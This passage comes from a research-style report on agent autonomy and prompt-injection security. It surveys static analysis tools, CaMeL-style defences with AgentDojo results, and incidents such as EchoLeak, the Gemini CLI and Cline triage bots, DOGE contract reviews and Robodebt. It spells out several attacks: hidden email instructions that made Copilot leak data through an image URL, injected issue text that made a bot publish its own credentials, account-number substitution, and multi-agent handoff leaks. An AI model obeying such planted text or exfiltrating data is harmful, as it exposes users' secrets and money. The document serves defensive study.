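Pydantic, a company that makes software for building agents, offers a feature with the same name. Its record of each run includes the program that the model wrote, so developers can read what ran. Someone can therefore score each run, but only after the model has written the program. A regulator who wanted to approve such a system in advance would have to assess the limits around it, such as which tools the subagents may use and how many subagents may run.

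### Letting software do the scoring

Cihon and colleagues hoped to extend their method to all open-source AutoGen applications with help from AI. More recent studies have mostly used static analysis, which examines a program without running it, to look for dangerous connections rather than assign levels of autonomy. *Agents as Software* (2026) lists what developers can check this way, including prompts, tool descriptions, policies and workflow structure.

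*AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool of the same name that graphs a project's agents, prompts, tools, memory and approval rules. The tool analyzed 5,399 agent projects from GitHub, taking a median of 14 seconds each. Suppose a research agent can search the web and hand work to a second agent, which can send email. No ordinary function call connects the search to the email, so older methods can miss the link. AgentFlow's graph includes the link, along with any rule that a person must approve the email. The tool can't predict which path the model will take, so it includes every path the program allows.

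AgentFlow found 238 projects (4.4%) in which text from a prompt could influence a sensitive tool. In 129 of them the tool could send something outside the system, and in 41 it could run commands or code. Two of the researchers checked 100 of AgentFlow's reports by hand and confirmed 73. In 25 of the 27 false alarms, AgentFlow traced the path correctly but overestimated what the tool at the end could do. For example, it flagged tools that could only read files or database records, and calculators that couldn't run general code. Like the human raters, AgentFlow had more trouble with what tools could do than with the connections between them.

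The researchers also checked 100 agents that had powerful tools but that AgentFlow hadn't flagged, and found nine missed risks. Much as in the AutoGen pilot, AgentFlow missed them mainly because developers had written their own wrappers around commands, attached tools while the program was running or built their own orchestration.

Automated analysis programs don't always agree on what a project contains, either. On the same 60 projects, AgentFlow found 738 agents and 314 tools or similar capabilities. Agent-Wiz, an older program, found 284 and 35. Agentic Radar found 149 and 54, though it failed to analyze 29 of the projects. Any autonomy score based on such an inventory would depend heavily on which program produced the inventory.

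*ACaM* (Santra, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on what the tools can do. A model usually chooses a tool by reading its description, but nothing guarantees that the description matches the code. In one example, two tools that look harmless alone leak an access key when used together. A news tool stores its key in memory that other tools share, and a second tool, which is supposed to save the user's preferences, sends everything in that memory to another server.

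ACaM determines 19 properties for each part of an agent, such as whether it reads secrets, contacts the network or starts other programs. Static analysis determines as many as it can. An LLM then fills in those that depend on what the code means, such as whether a condition checks the user's privileges, but it can't change a fact that static analysis established. On 24 agents that the researchers had labeled by hand, 14 of them with planted leaks, ACaM had an F1 score of 0.983. Static analysis alone scored 0.934, and the best LLM-only methods averaged 0.814. When the researchers repeated the analysis 15 times, only 0.5% to 2% of the answers changed between runs.

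This is far more consistent than the human raters' scores for actions, although the two results aren't directly comparable. One reason may be that ACaM relies on narrow questions. It's easier to decide whether a function starts another program than to decide whether an application's actions deserve a middle or a high score.

ACaM measures an agent's reach and largely ignores its control flow. It assumes the worst case, that the model may call any available tool in any order. Some of the flaws it found don't involve the model's choices. Santra and colleagues built working attacks for ten flaws in real agents. In two of these attacks, a tampered file ran the attacker's code as soon as the agent started, before the model had chosen any action. Both require an attacker who can already write files to the machine, but no autonomy score, however consistent, would have revealed the two flaws.

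ACaM handles only Python, and it can't cover code that changes itself after deployment, remote services whose code is hidden, or code that is built during the run. It marks what it can't resolve as unknown instead of safe, and for an agent that writes its own orchestration, that may be the most accurate answer possible in advance.

### Scoring from public documents

Most commercial agents are closed products, so outsiders can't inspect their code. The AI Agent Index, a public database run by academic researchers, relies on what developers publish. The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), found plenty of information about what agents could do but little about safety. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined fewer agents in more depth in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They filled in 45 fields for each of 30 widely used products, using documentation, websites,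 demos and correspondence with developers. They didn't test how the agents behaved, and even for open-source agents they read the documentation instead of the code.

The 2025 edition rates autonomy by the user's role, on the five levels from operator (L1) to observer (L5) that Feng and colleagues had proposed. Many products get a range:

- Claude Code is at L1 to L4. In plan mode it resembles a simple chatbot, while with automatic approval it can take many steps without asking.
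- ChatGPT Agent is at L2 to L4, and asks for approval before sensitive steps such as paying at a checkout.
- Perplexity's Comet browser is at L4 to L5, with little opportunity for the user to step in during a task.
- HubSpot's Breeze agents are at L1 to L3 while a business designs them, but at L5 once they run on automatic triggers.

A range from L1 to L4 covers most of the scale, so a buyer can learn little from it about how a product will behave in their own office. The product's level depends on how each customer sets it up, and only live usage data can show which settings people choose. For platforms that let customers build agents, Staufer and colleagues rated the most capable version a customer could readily create, which may be quite different from the typical one.

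The Index's reviewers found discrepancies in 37 of the 1,350 fields (2.7%) and resolved them through discussion. This rate isn't comparable to the kappa scores from the AutoGen pilot, because each reviewer checked an existing answer instead of starting from scratch. Each expert was also responsible for particular fields across all the agents. This helps keep the ratings consistent, but it doesn't show whether a different expert would have chosen the same levels.

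Its most useful result may be how much is missing. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 fields. The gaps are much worse for safety, where 135 of 240 fields are empty. Several of the facts they looked for would help someone judge whether an agent's mistakes could be contained:

- **Sandboxing.** Developers document some form of isolation for only nine of the 30 agents.
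- **Stopping.** Twenty agents have a documented way to pause or stop them. Four that act autonomously have none, and some business platforms let customers stop only all their agents at once.
- **Monitoring.** For many business products, it is unclear whether customers can follow what an agent does in an individual run.
- **Testing.** For 25 agents, developers publish no results from internal safety tests, and for 23 there is no information about testing by outsiders.

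Missing documentation doesn't prove that a safeguard is missing. The Index distinguishes "none found" from confirmed absence, and a developer may keep its test results private. Staufer and colleagues gave companies four weeks to correct the entries but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. More autonomous products aren't reliably better documented. Developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy, according to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*. Many developers evaluate mainly the underlying language model, Staufer says in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, although an agent's safety also depends on its planning, tools, memory and policies.

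The Index can't show whether agents are riskier than fixed pipelines, because it excludes them. To qualify, a product had to choose its own tools, make at least three tool calls without help, and handle a range of tasks. The invoice pipeline would fail all three tests, even though it moves money unsupervised.

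## Does a fixed sequence of steps protect against hostile input?

An experiment can change only how a system orders its steps, so it can compare fixed and free designs more directly than a database of products can. If fixing the order stops attacks, the ladder measures something real about security. If attacks still work, a low rung is little reassurance that a system can safely read text from untrusted sources.

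Hostile text can cause harm in two ways. In a control-flow attack, it changes which step runs next, as when OWASP's email assistant is tricked into forwarding mail it was only meant to summarize. In a data-flow attack, the system takes a step it would have taken anyway, but the text changes that step's inputs, such as the recipient of a message or the amount of a payment.

An attacker can't change which steps the invoice pipeline runs (a control-flow attack), but can change the data those steps use (a data-flow attack). If hidden text in an emailed bill leads the model to return a fraudster's account number, the pipeline still runs every step in the order the programmers chose, and it pays the fraudster. The fixed sequence does prevent some harm, because the same email couldn't make the pipeline send out the company's customer list when none of its steps does that.

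### Designs that fix something first

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six designs in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. All six are meant to ensure that once a model has read untrusted text, the text cannot trigger any consequential action. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable security guarantees, so each design gives up some flexibility for protection.

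In the action-selector design, the model chooses from a list of actions that developers set in advance, and it never sees the results. A shop's chatbot might choose between sending a link to the customer's last order and opening the page for changing a password. Text in the order record can't influence the model, because the model never sees the record. But the chatbot also can't react to the results of its actions or handle a request that requires an action outside the list.

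In plan-then-execute, the model itself fixes the list of tool calls, using only the user's request. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, it plans one call to read the calendar and another to email the boss. An attacker who has planted text in a calendar entry can't add a third call, but can change the body of the email. This design suits an email assistant, which rarely needs a stranger's message to determine its next action. It suits open-ended work less well, because the system can't use the result of one step to choose the next. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) adds that a fixed plan becomes a problem when it is wrong and the system can't make another.

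A short list of tools isn't necessarily a safe one either. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant whose plan allows it only to find and move files. Hostile text could still lead it to find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

The map-reduce design fixes the form of the model's answer. In one of the paper's examples, an agent must find the files that contain this month's invoices and email them to the accounting department. A separate model call reads each file and may answer only yes or no. A malicious file can cause the model to count it as an invoice, but it can't affect how the system treats the other files. The design also prevents the system from comparing files while reading them.

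Map-reduce can protect the contents of a step as well as the order of steps, because an output limited to yes or no can't contain an account number. That wouldn't help the invoice pipeline, which needs the number itself. A format check would reject a sentence in place of a number, but it would accept the fraudster's account number, which has the same format as the supplier's.

### How CaMeL works

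CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), fixes a whole program and also controls what data may enter each step. It uses two models. The privileged model plans but never reads untrusted text, and the quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. Suppose an employee asks a CaMeL assistant to pay today's bill from a supplier called Northgate. The privileged model might write this:

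```
email = find_email(sender="Northgate", date="today")
bill = ask_quarantined_model("Find the account and amount", email)
send_money(bill.account, bill.amount)
```

The system then works as follows, according to the description by Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*:

1. The privileged model writes the program, in a restricted form of Python, from the trusted request alone. It hasn't seen the email.
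2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It stores the email in a variable whose contents the privileged model never sees.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns the account number and the amount. It can return wrong values, but it can't call a tool.
4. The interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. The account number and the amount both carry the label of the email.
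5. Before each tool call, a data rule examines the tool, the values and their labels, and allows or refuses the call. If the company's rule is that account numbers must come from a trusted source, the interpreter refuses this payment.

Writing the plan first stops a control-flow attack, because a hidden instruction can't add a line to a finished program. But the plan alone would still pay the fraudster, as the invoice pipeline does, because it already includes `send_money` and the quarantined model supplies the account number. Only the labels and data rules can stop that payment. To pay the bill, the privileged model would have to write a plan that looks up Northgate's account in the company's own supplier records.

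Software can also check a plan written as code before it runs. Nikolaou and colleagues built an addition to CaMeL that turns the program into a map of its possible paths and tests rules against all of them. One example rule is that nobody may cut a computer off from the network without approval from the incident-response team. If a path breaks the rule, the privileged model gets a description of that path and tries to repair the plan. The checker assumes that a loop may repeat any number of times, so it may reject some safe plans. Checking the plan this way partly answers the worry that nobody can list an agent's paths beforehand, because the checker can examine them before the first tool call even though the model chose the steps.

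Untrusted data can still affect the order of steps in a "fixed" sequence, because the program can contain branches. For example, it might pay a bill today if it's overdue and on Friday if it isn't, and a line in the email could determine which branch runs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering. An attacker can make the program take a branch that is already in the plan but can't add a new one.

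### What the protection costs

Researchers usually test such defences on AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces with email, files, chat, bank accounts and travel bookings. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attacker's goals. The test pairs each task with every goal for the same workplace, making 949 pairs, and plants the attacker's text where the agent's tools will return it. Researchers then measure separately how many tasks the agent completes and how many attacks succeed.

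Several teams have rerun CaMeL on AgentDojo, and it stopped nearly every attack but solved far fewer tasks than an unprotected agent. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with GPT-5.2, a free loop solved 86.5% of 96 tasks, while CaMeL in its strictest mode solved 36.5%. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, which solved 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. These teams adapted CaMeL to their own test setups, which may have reduced the number of tasks it solved.

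In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) separated the drawbacks of the data rules from those of the plan by running CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, with the data rules off and then on.

| Model | Data rules | Tasks solved | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
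| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

The rules blocked the last few attacks and nearly halved the number of tasks solved. The rules inherently forbid some of the lost tasks, such as paying a bill according to a file that an outsider could have edited.

Planning ahead also reduces the number of tasks an agent solves, because the privileged model has to write code that handles results it hasn't seen. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add the format of each tool's results to its description before CaMeL became reasonably useful. On AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for teams of agents, CaMeL without data rules still had a success rate 21.6 percentage points lower than free loops, on average over five models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the gap was 13.4 points. Better models may therefore lose fewer tasks to planning ahead, but they can't recover the tasks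 lost to the data rules, since even a better plan can't use data that the rules forbid.

Garby and colleagues built an agent, Randori, that recovers much of the lost usefulness. Its planning model may mark certain untrusted data as acceptable for a particular step, but only before it has read any of that data. With GPT-5.2, Randori solved 36 of 48 banking runs, and across three models it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. Both failures came from the same case, in which the user asks the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file and the attacker has replaced the file's contents.

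No labelling system can distinguish the attack from the user's task in that case, because the user asked for exactly this flow of data. The invoice pipeline also fits this description, since its only task is to make the payments specified in incoming emails.

### Same model, same tools, different order

Few experiments hold the model and tools constant and vary only the orchestration. The closest ones compare an agent that chooses each step as it goes with one that follows a plan the model wrote beforehand. They don't compare a developer-written workflow with an agent that does the same job.

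The best evidence that fixing the order helps comes from Peters-Gill and colleagues. They divided AgentDojo's tools among small teams of agents and tested five models on all 949 attacks. In one setup, every agent chose its next step freely in a loop, and in the other, every agent used CaMeL's plan and quarantined reader, without its data rules. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded in the first setup and 0.2% in the second.

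| Model | Free loop | CaMeL without data rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Two older models account for almost all of the improvement. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in a free loop, so a fixed plan could not improve its result. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating that result as proof of immunity, because attackers who adapt to their target have broken through every leading model in large-scale tests. A fixed plan also still protects when the model fails to resist an attack, which has some value for a developer who can't predict future attacks.

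AgentDojo's standard attacks are mostly attempts to give the agent a new task, which a fixed plan prevents. Garby and colleagues found that in 97 of the 144 pairs of tasks and attacks in the banking tests, the attack needs a tool call or file access that the plan for the task would never contain. Writing the plan first is therefore generally enough to stop the attack in about two thirds of the pairs, whatever the data rules are. The same design would score differently on a benchmark with a different mix of attacks.

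Choi and colleagues tested such a mix, using GPT-5.2 throughout, against 108 attacks they wrote. The attacks do not change the user's task but disguise the attacker's data as something trustworthy, such as the name of an email's sender.

| Setup | Data attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Free loop | 49.1% |
| Plan-then-execute (a system called IsolateGPT) | 40.7% |
| CaMeL without data rules | 25.0% |
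| CaMeL with its normal data rules | 23.1% |
| CaMeL in strict mode | 0% |

Switching from a free loop to plan-then-execute stopped only nine more of the 108 attacks, a difference that could be due to chance. CaMeL without data rules stopped more, but it also changes which model reads the untrusted text, so the fixed plan may not account for all of the improvement. Adding CaMeL's normal data rules helped little, which Choi and colleagues attributed to a programming error that dropped values' labels when the quarantined model extracted them. CaMeL's strict mode, which also tracks data that affects a result indirectly by determining which branch runs, stopped every attack.

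The same study included 935 ordinary attacks that try to give the agent new instructions. They succeeded 0.2% of the time against the free loop and at most 0.7% of the time in any setup. With this model, fixing the order of steps made almost no difference to these attacks, even though they are the kind it should have helped with most.

*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) isolates the effect of a plan check more cleanly, using 90 cases in which the attacker alters a step that the task needs. In one, an agent has to settle a dispute over a damaged item. The shop's order record authorizes a refund of $899.99, but the buyer's evidence includes a false reason to pay $1,074.99. Issuing a refund is the right next step, so an agent that is fooled gets only the amount wrong.

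Each of five models faced 1,433 attacks under each defence. With no defence, 17.0% of the attacks succeeded on average. A filter that removes suspicious text from tool results cut this to 6.6%. When a checklist of values and a check that each call fits a planned sequence were added to the filter, the rate was 7.0%, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 98.0% to 88.9%. Zhang and colleagues examined runs by two of the models and found that, of 57 harmful calls, the sequence check had blocked none and the checklist had blocked three.

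CaMeL with data rules cut the attacks to 1.3% but completed only 13.3% of ordinary tasks. Zhang and colleagues wrote their own rules, so another team's rules might allow more tasks to be completed. The models in this study and in Choi and colleagues' study are also at least about a year old, and newer ones may be harder to deceive about a refund or a sender. But a model that ignores hidden instructions can still treat a false statement as true, which is enough for a data-flow attack.

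Zhang and colleagues define an injection as text meant to settle a decision that its source has no authority to settle, whether or not it reads like an instruction. In the refund case, the user has said that the amount should come from the order record. The invoice pipeline has no such record, so its developers have in effect given everyone who can send an email the authority to specify the account.

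Other comparisons change the orchestration without fixing it:

- *COPEX* (2026) compared a plain free loop with one that also criticizes its own work, using six attacks. The average success rate was identical for two models and six or seven points lower with self-criticism for the other two.
- *OMNI-LEAK* (2026) varied the number of agents and found no consistent pattern for most models.
- *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) arranged agents in a star, a chain or a branching graph. Which layout was most vulnerable depended on the model.

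None of these results suggests that danger rises steadily from simple designs to complex ones. They don't rule it out either, because nearly all the designs are close to the complex end of the range.

### Fixed plans that give control away

A fixed plan can still let an attacker choose the steps. One of AgentDojo's banking tasks asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In the runs by Garby and colleagues, CaMeL's privileged model sometimes wrote a program that reads each instruction and calls the tool that instruction names. The program never changed during the run, but the file determined which tools it called. With the data rules off, the attack succeeded in two runs.

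An attacker can also gain control when one agent hands work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a team of three CaMeL agents to send a coworker a summary of job applications. One agent fetched the applications from a database, and the coordinating agent put the summary into its request to a messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as trusted, including an instruction that had come from the database, and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Each agent followed its own plan. Every attack that got past CaMeL in their main experiment worked this way.

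Their remedy is to send instructions and data separately, so that the receiving agent's planner never sees text that came from a tool. With that change, none of the attacks succeeded against any of the five models. They also prove that whenever one such agent can call another and any tool returns untrusted data, some ordinary request will let that data shape a plan, even if each agent is secure on its own. This matters for assembly-line workflows, where the steps run in a fixed order but an agent carries out each one. Unless something separates data from instructions between steps, hostile text from one step can become part of the next agent's instructions.

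A third way to lose control is to let the plan change in response to what the system reads. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) contrasts CaMeL, whose plan depends only on the task, with Progent, a defence that restricts an agent's tool calls. Progent can pass raw tool results to a model that updates its restrictions, so an attacker can use those results to attack that model.

Conversely, a free loop can be secure if data rules govern what it does. FIDES and TACIT both work this way. In TACIT, a system by Odersky and colleagues, the model writes code as it goes, and a type checker rejects code that would send secret data outside. Garby and colleagues report that TACIT resisted all but one of 1,926 attacks in tests on all of AgentDojo's workplaces with two models. The system described in *SecureClaw* also keeps the free loop. It solved 59 ordinary tasks, compared with CaMeL's 29, though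 it let a few attacks through.

### What untrusted text can influence

Fixing the order of steps does reduce one kind of attack, sometimes greatly, so the ladder has some value as a measure of risk. But the experiments suggest that an agent's rung matters less than whether untrusted data can influence the choice of the next step or what goes into it. The ladder records who picks the steps, but not what they had read when they picked them.

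| Design | Who picks the steps | Can untrusted text change the next step? | Can it change a step's contents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice pipeline | Developer | No | Yes, including the account number |
| Router that reads customers' emails | Model, among the developer's branches | Yes, among those branches | Depends on the branch |
| Plan-then-execute | Model, before reading | No | Yes |
| CaMeL with data rules | Model, before reading | Only among branches in the plan | Only where the rules allow |
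| Free loop with data rules | Model, during the run | Only where the rules allow | Only where the rules allow |
| Free loop without data rules | Model, during the run | Yes, to any available tool | Yes |

*Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) reasonably favors workflows that developers write in advance, because a compromised step can use only the tools assigned to it. But the paper also warns that an attacker who takes over a router can connect a user with few privileges to an agent with many. The attacker may not need to reach the router directly. In some workflows the routing code reads a shared record of the work so far, and *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) notes that a compromised earlier step can alter that record to redirect later requests.

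Suppose a shop's developers write one branch that answers questions and another that issues refunds, and a model reads each customer's email to choose between them. This router gets one star in the smolagents table, whereas CaMeL resembles the code agents at the top because its model writes the program. A deceptive email can push the router into the refund branch, but it can't add a refund to a CaMeL plan that doesn't contain one. CaMeL is still safer here, because its model finishes planning before the customer's text arrives.

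The company with the invoice pipeline could apply this by using an assistant that writes a new plan for each bill but can take account numbers only from the supplier records. The assistant would rank above the pipeline on any scale of control-flow autonomy, but it would be much harder for a stranger to steal from the company by email.

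## Harms from fixed AI pipelines

The invoice pipeline is hypothetical, but researchers, courts and public inquiries have documented harm, or near misses, in real systems with mostly fixed steps. These systems include an office assistant, bots that sort bug reports, AI reviews of contracts and grants, and two government benefit systems that used no language model.

These cases show that fixed pipelines can cause harm, but not how often they do. Security researchers look for flaws in famous products, and inquiries examine schemes that have already gone badly wrong, but nobody counts the pipelines that run for years without trouble. The cases therefore can't show whether systems on low rungs do more or less harm than agents. They can help us judge whether giving the model less freedom would have prevented the harm.

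### A leak from an office assistant

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails, files and chats. According to Microsoft, it follows a set order of steps: it receives a question, searches for relevant material that the employee is allowed to see, passes the question and the material to the model, processes the response and returns it. The processing can include further searches, but the model doesn't choose each step.

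In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs found a way to steal data from Copilot and reported it to Microsoft. They named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* that the attacker only had to send an employee an email. It contained instructions that seemed to be meant for the employee, and it covered many everyday topics, so Copilot's search was likely to find it. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, the model put sensitive text into the web address of an image. The employee's software tried to load the image, which sent the text to the attacker without a click. Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak* that Copilot couldn't send emails on its own, so the attack sent the data out when Copilot's answer was displayed.

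Researchers demonstrated EchoLeak, but there is no evidence that criminals used it. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the details became public in June, and confirmed that no customers were affected. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized to cause concrete data exfiltration", but write that the private report and early fix prevented harm. Still, a real theft would have been hard to notice, since a victim might have seen only a broken image. The lecture slides in UT Austin's *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta* also point out that disclosure can't be undone.

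Incident databases don't always separate a demonstrated flaw from a theft. In June 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, another way to steal data through Copilot. OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, describes the attack as "directly causing harm". But according to The Next Web, Microsoft fixed the flaw before anyone exploited it and has no evidence of malicious use. Anyone using the monitor to compare pipelines with agents would have to recheck entries like this one.

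### Bots that sort bug reports

Some developers use a language model to triage the issues people file on their GitHub repositories (shared project folders). They run it through GitHub Actions, an automation system in which a file sets which event starts a job and which steps follow.

These bots are as hard to assign to a level of autonomy as Anthropic's pipelines of agents. Code fixes the trigger and often the prompt, but the middle step may be an agent that chooses its own tool calls.

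Google's bot for Gemini CLI, its command-line agent, had only a few tools, which let it print text and view, edit or comment on issues. In *PromptPwnd*, Daelman describes how researchers at Aikido Security hid instructions in an issue and got the bot to publish its own access credentials there. One of the credentials the bot could reach allowed changes to the repository. The researchers used a private copy with test credentials, so they stole nothing, and Google fixed the flaw within four days of their report. Daelman writes that at least five Fortune 500 companies had the same kind of weakness, but doesn't name them. Aikido sells software that finds such flaws, so it has an interest in making them seem common.

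The coding tool Cline had a similar bot, and its case ended with an unauthorized release. On 21 December 2025, Cline's developers set up a job that ran Claude whenever someone opened an issue. Adnan Khan (2026) reports in *Clinejection* that any GitHub user could trigger the job, and that Claude could edit files, fetch web pages and run any command. Although the trigger was fixed, Claude's freedom to choose its next steps once running was close to the top of the ladder.

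The bot's permissions let it read Cline's code and write to issues, but not change the code or publish a release. But according to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), it shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with a separate job that published a test version every night. An attacker who got the bot to run a command could plant files in the cache. The nightly job, which had the credentials for publishing Cline, would then load them. That job followed a fixed script, so the attacker needed the model's freedom only to get the command run.

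Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026 and got no useful reply for more than five weeks. After Khan published it on 9 February, Cline removed the bot within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but deleted the wrong one for npm, the service that distributes its command-line program. On 17 February someone used the npm credential that still worked to publish a version of the program that also installed OpenClaw, an unrelated open-source program.

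Users downloaded that version about 4,000 times in the eight hours before Cline withdrew it, according to The Hacker News (2026). The harm was small, because OpenClaw isn't malicious and users could remove it with one command. The maintainers rated the severity as low in their advisory, OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026). A hostile program in the same release could have stolen developers' passwords, and removing the program wouldn't have undone the theft. The credentials for Cline's much more popular editor extension were exposed in the same way, but Cline replaced those successfully.

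Khan calls the bot the thief's most obvious way in but says the evidence is inconclusive. The timing is a further clue. According to *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, an outside account opened and closed a series of test issues in Cline's repository on 31 January, the same day that Khan says suspicious failures started in the nightly job.

Attackers can hijack this kind of automation even when it contains no model. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) describes at least 83 malicious issues, code proposals and comments that someone posted to 61 public repositories, most of them within 43 minutes on 1 September 2026. They contained hidden commands that would run if a job pasted the text directly into a command line. The security company Radware found evidence that the commands ran in two cases, but couldn't tell whether they altered any code.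 The jobs had no control-flow autonomy, but were vulnerable because they could run a stranger's text as a command.

### Reviews of contracts and grants

A fixed pipeline can go wrong without an attacker. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting group in the Trump administration, used a language model to look for contracts that the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) could cancel. The engineer Sahil Lavingia wrote the script, which first extracted details from each contract and then prompted the model to decide whether the contract was "munchable", meaning that the VA could do without it. ProPublica examined the code and found that both steps used only the first 10,000 characters. The instructions didn't define core medical services or necessary consultants.

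The VA contract script was a fixed pipeline, since the model answered the same questions about every contract and chose no steps. It still made serious mistakes, such as greatly overstating the value of some contracts. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reports that the script flagged more than 2,000 contracts and that the VA had cancelled some 600, though the script did not necessarily cause those cancellations. Lavingia says that VA staff later corrected the script's errors, and the VA told ProPublica that employees review each contract several times before cancelling or reducing it. If those reviews were careful, they may have prevented most of the harm, but we can't tell from the cancellation figures how careful they were.

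DOGE staff also used ChatGPT to review grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), the federal agency that funds research and culture. They gave it short descriptions of the grants and a standard question that began "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The answer had to start with yes or no and stay under 120 characters, according to Reader Supported News' *Judge Rules DOGE’s Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional*.

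The model had almost no freedom here either, and people decided whether to act on its answers. According to SDNY Blog, the court found that DOGE officials "exercised decisive authority" over which grants to end. It also ruled that the officials had no legal power to end the grants and had discriminated against particular viewpoints.

On 7 May 2026 the judge ordered the NEH to reinstate more than 1,400 grants and barred the government from spending the more than $100 million elsewhere, according to Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* (2026). The effect could therefore be formally undone, but the order doesn't require immediate payment, and reinstatement can't restore the time researchers lost.

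### Two benefit systems without language models

A fully predetermined procedure can do a lot of harm when it judges many people with little review, as two older systems show. Michigan's MiDAS and Australia's Robodebt both applied programmed rules to wage or tax records, so hostile text played no part. In both cases, an important rule spread a person's income evenly over a long period.

Suppose a woman earns $1,300 a week for the first three weeks of a 13-week quarter, then loses her job and claims unemployment benefits for the other ten weeks. Her $3,900 in earnings averages $300 a week over the quarter. She truthfully reports no earnings for the ten weeks, but the average makes it look as though she worked through all of them and hid her pay.

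**MiDAS** judged claims for unemployment benefits in Michigan from October 2013 to August 2015. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the system flagged 53,633 cases as fraud, and that a state review of some of them found 93% were wrong. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* gives a figure of at least 20,000 false accusations, while Bridge Michigan writes that the system flagged 40,000 people with valid claims and that many had to pay money back.

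A later review of 28,000 cases found a lower error rate. By May 2017 the state had checked 14,454 of them and overturned 6,872, or 47.5%, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017). The two reviews must have covered largely different cases, because the later one had overturned far fewer findings than the 20,000 already known to be false. Of the 6,872 overturned findings, 72% resulted from averaging wages over a quarter. Government Technology describes another cause, a data-import fault that often led MiDAS to accuse people without all the information it needed.

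Refunds could repair some of the damage, though for some people they came years after the accusation. When the reviews ended in August 2017, the state was refunding more than $20.8 million, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019, looked for welfare payments that the government could reclaim. It used averaged income from tax records to work out what people should have received each fortnight, which produced false debts for people with irregular hours. *Accountability and justice*, the report of an inquiry held before the Royal Commission into the scheme, estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for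 almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a statement by the Prime Minister of Australia, puts the number of victims higher, at more than 500,000.

The Royal Commission, a public inquiry, reported in July 2023 that the scheme gave inaccurate results and broke the law on calculating income, according to a summary by APRA (2024), an Australian financial regulator. The government has cancelled or refunded A$1.76 billion in debts, and later compensation brings the total redress to about A$2.4 billion, The Independent reports. The scheme also caused severe hardship and was linked to several suicides.

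Both systems were predictable. Anyone who read the averaging rule could have worked out in advance which workers would be wrongly accused. The computers followed the rule correctly, so checking that the steps ran in the right order wouldn't have revealed the problem. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the Australian government kept the scheme going for almost three years after it came under heavy public criticism.

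### What would have prevented the harm

The table lists answers to the same counterfactual question for each case. These answers are judgments based on how each system worked, because nobody has rerun the events with one safeguard changed.

| Case | Less freedom for the model? | Narrower permissions? | Better input? | Review or appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Little to remove | Yes, by blocking the outgoing channel | Yes, by keeping outside emails away from private data | No, the data left as the answer appeared |
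| Google's triage bot | Yes, if it could only pick a label | Yes, by keeping credentials out of reach | Yes, if only trusted users' text reached it | Yes, if a person checked each edit first |
| Cline's triage bot | Yes, if it could only pick a label | Yes, by removing commands and the shared cache | Yes, if only trusted users' text reached it | Yes, if a person checked each command |
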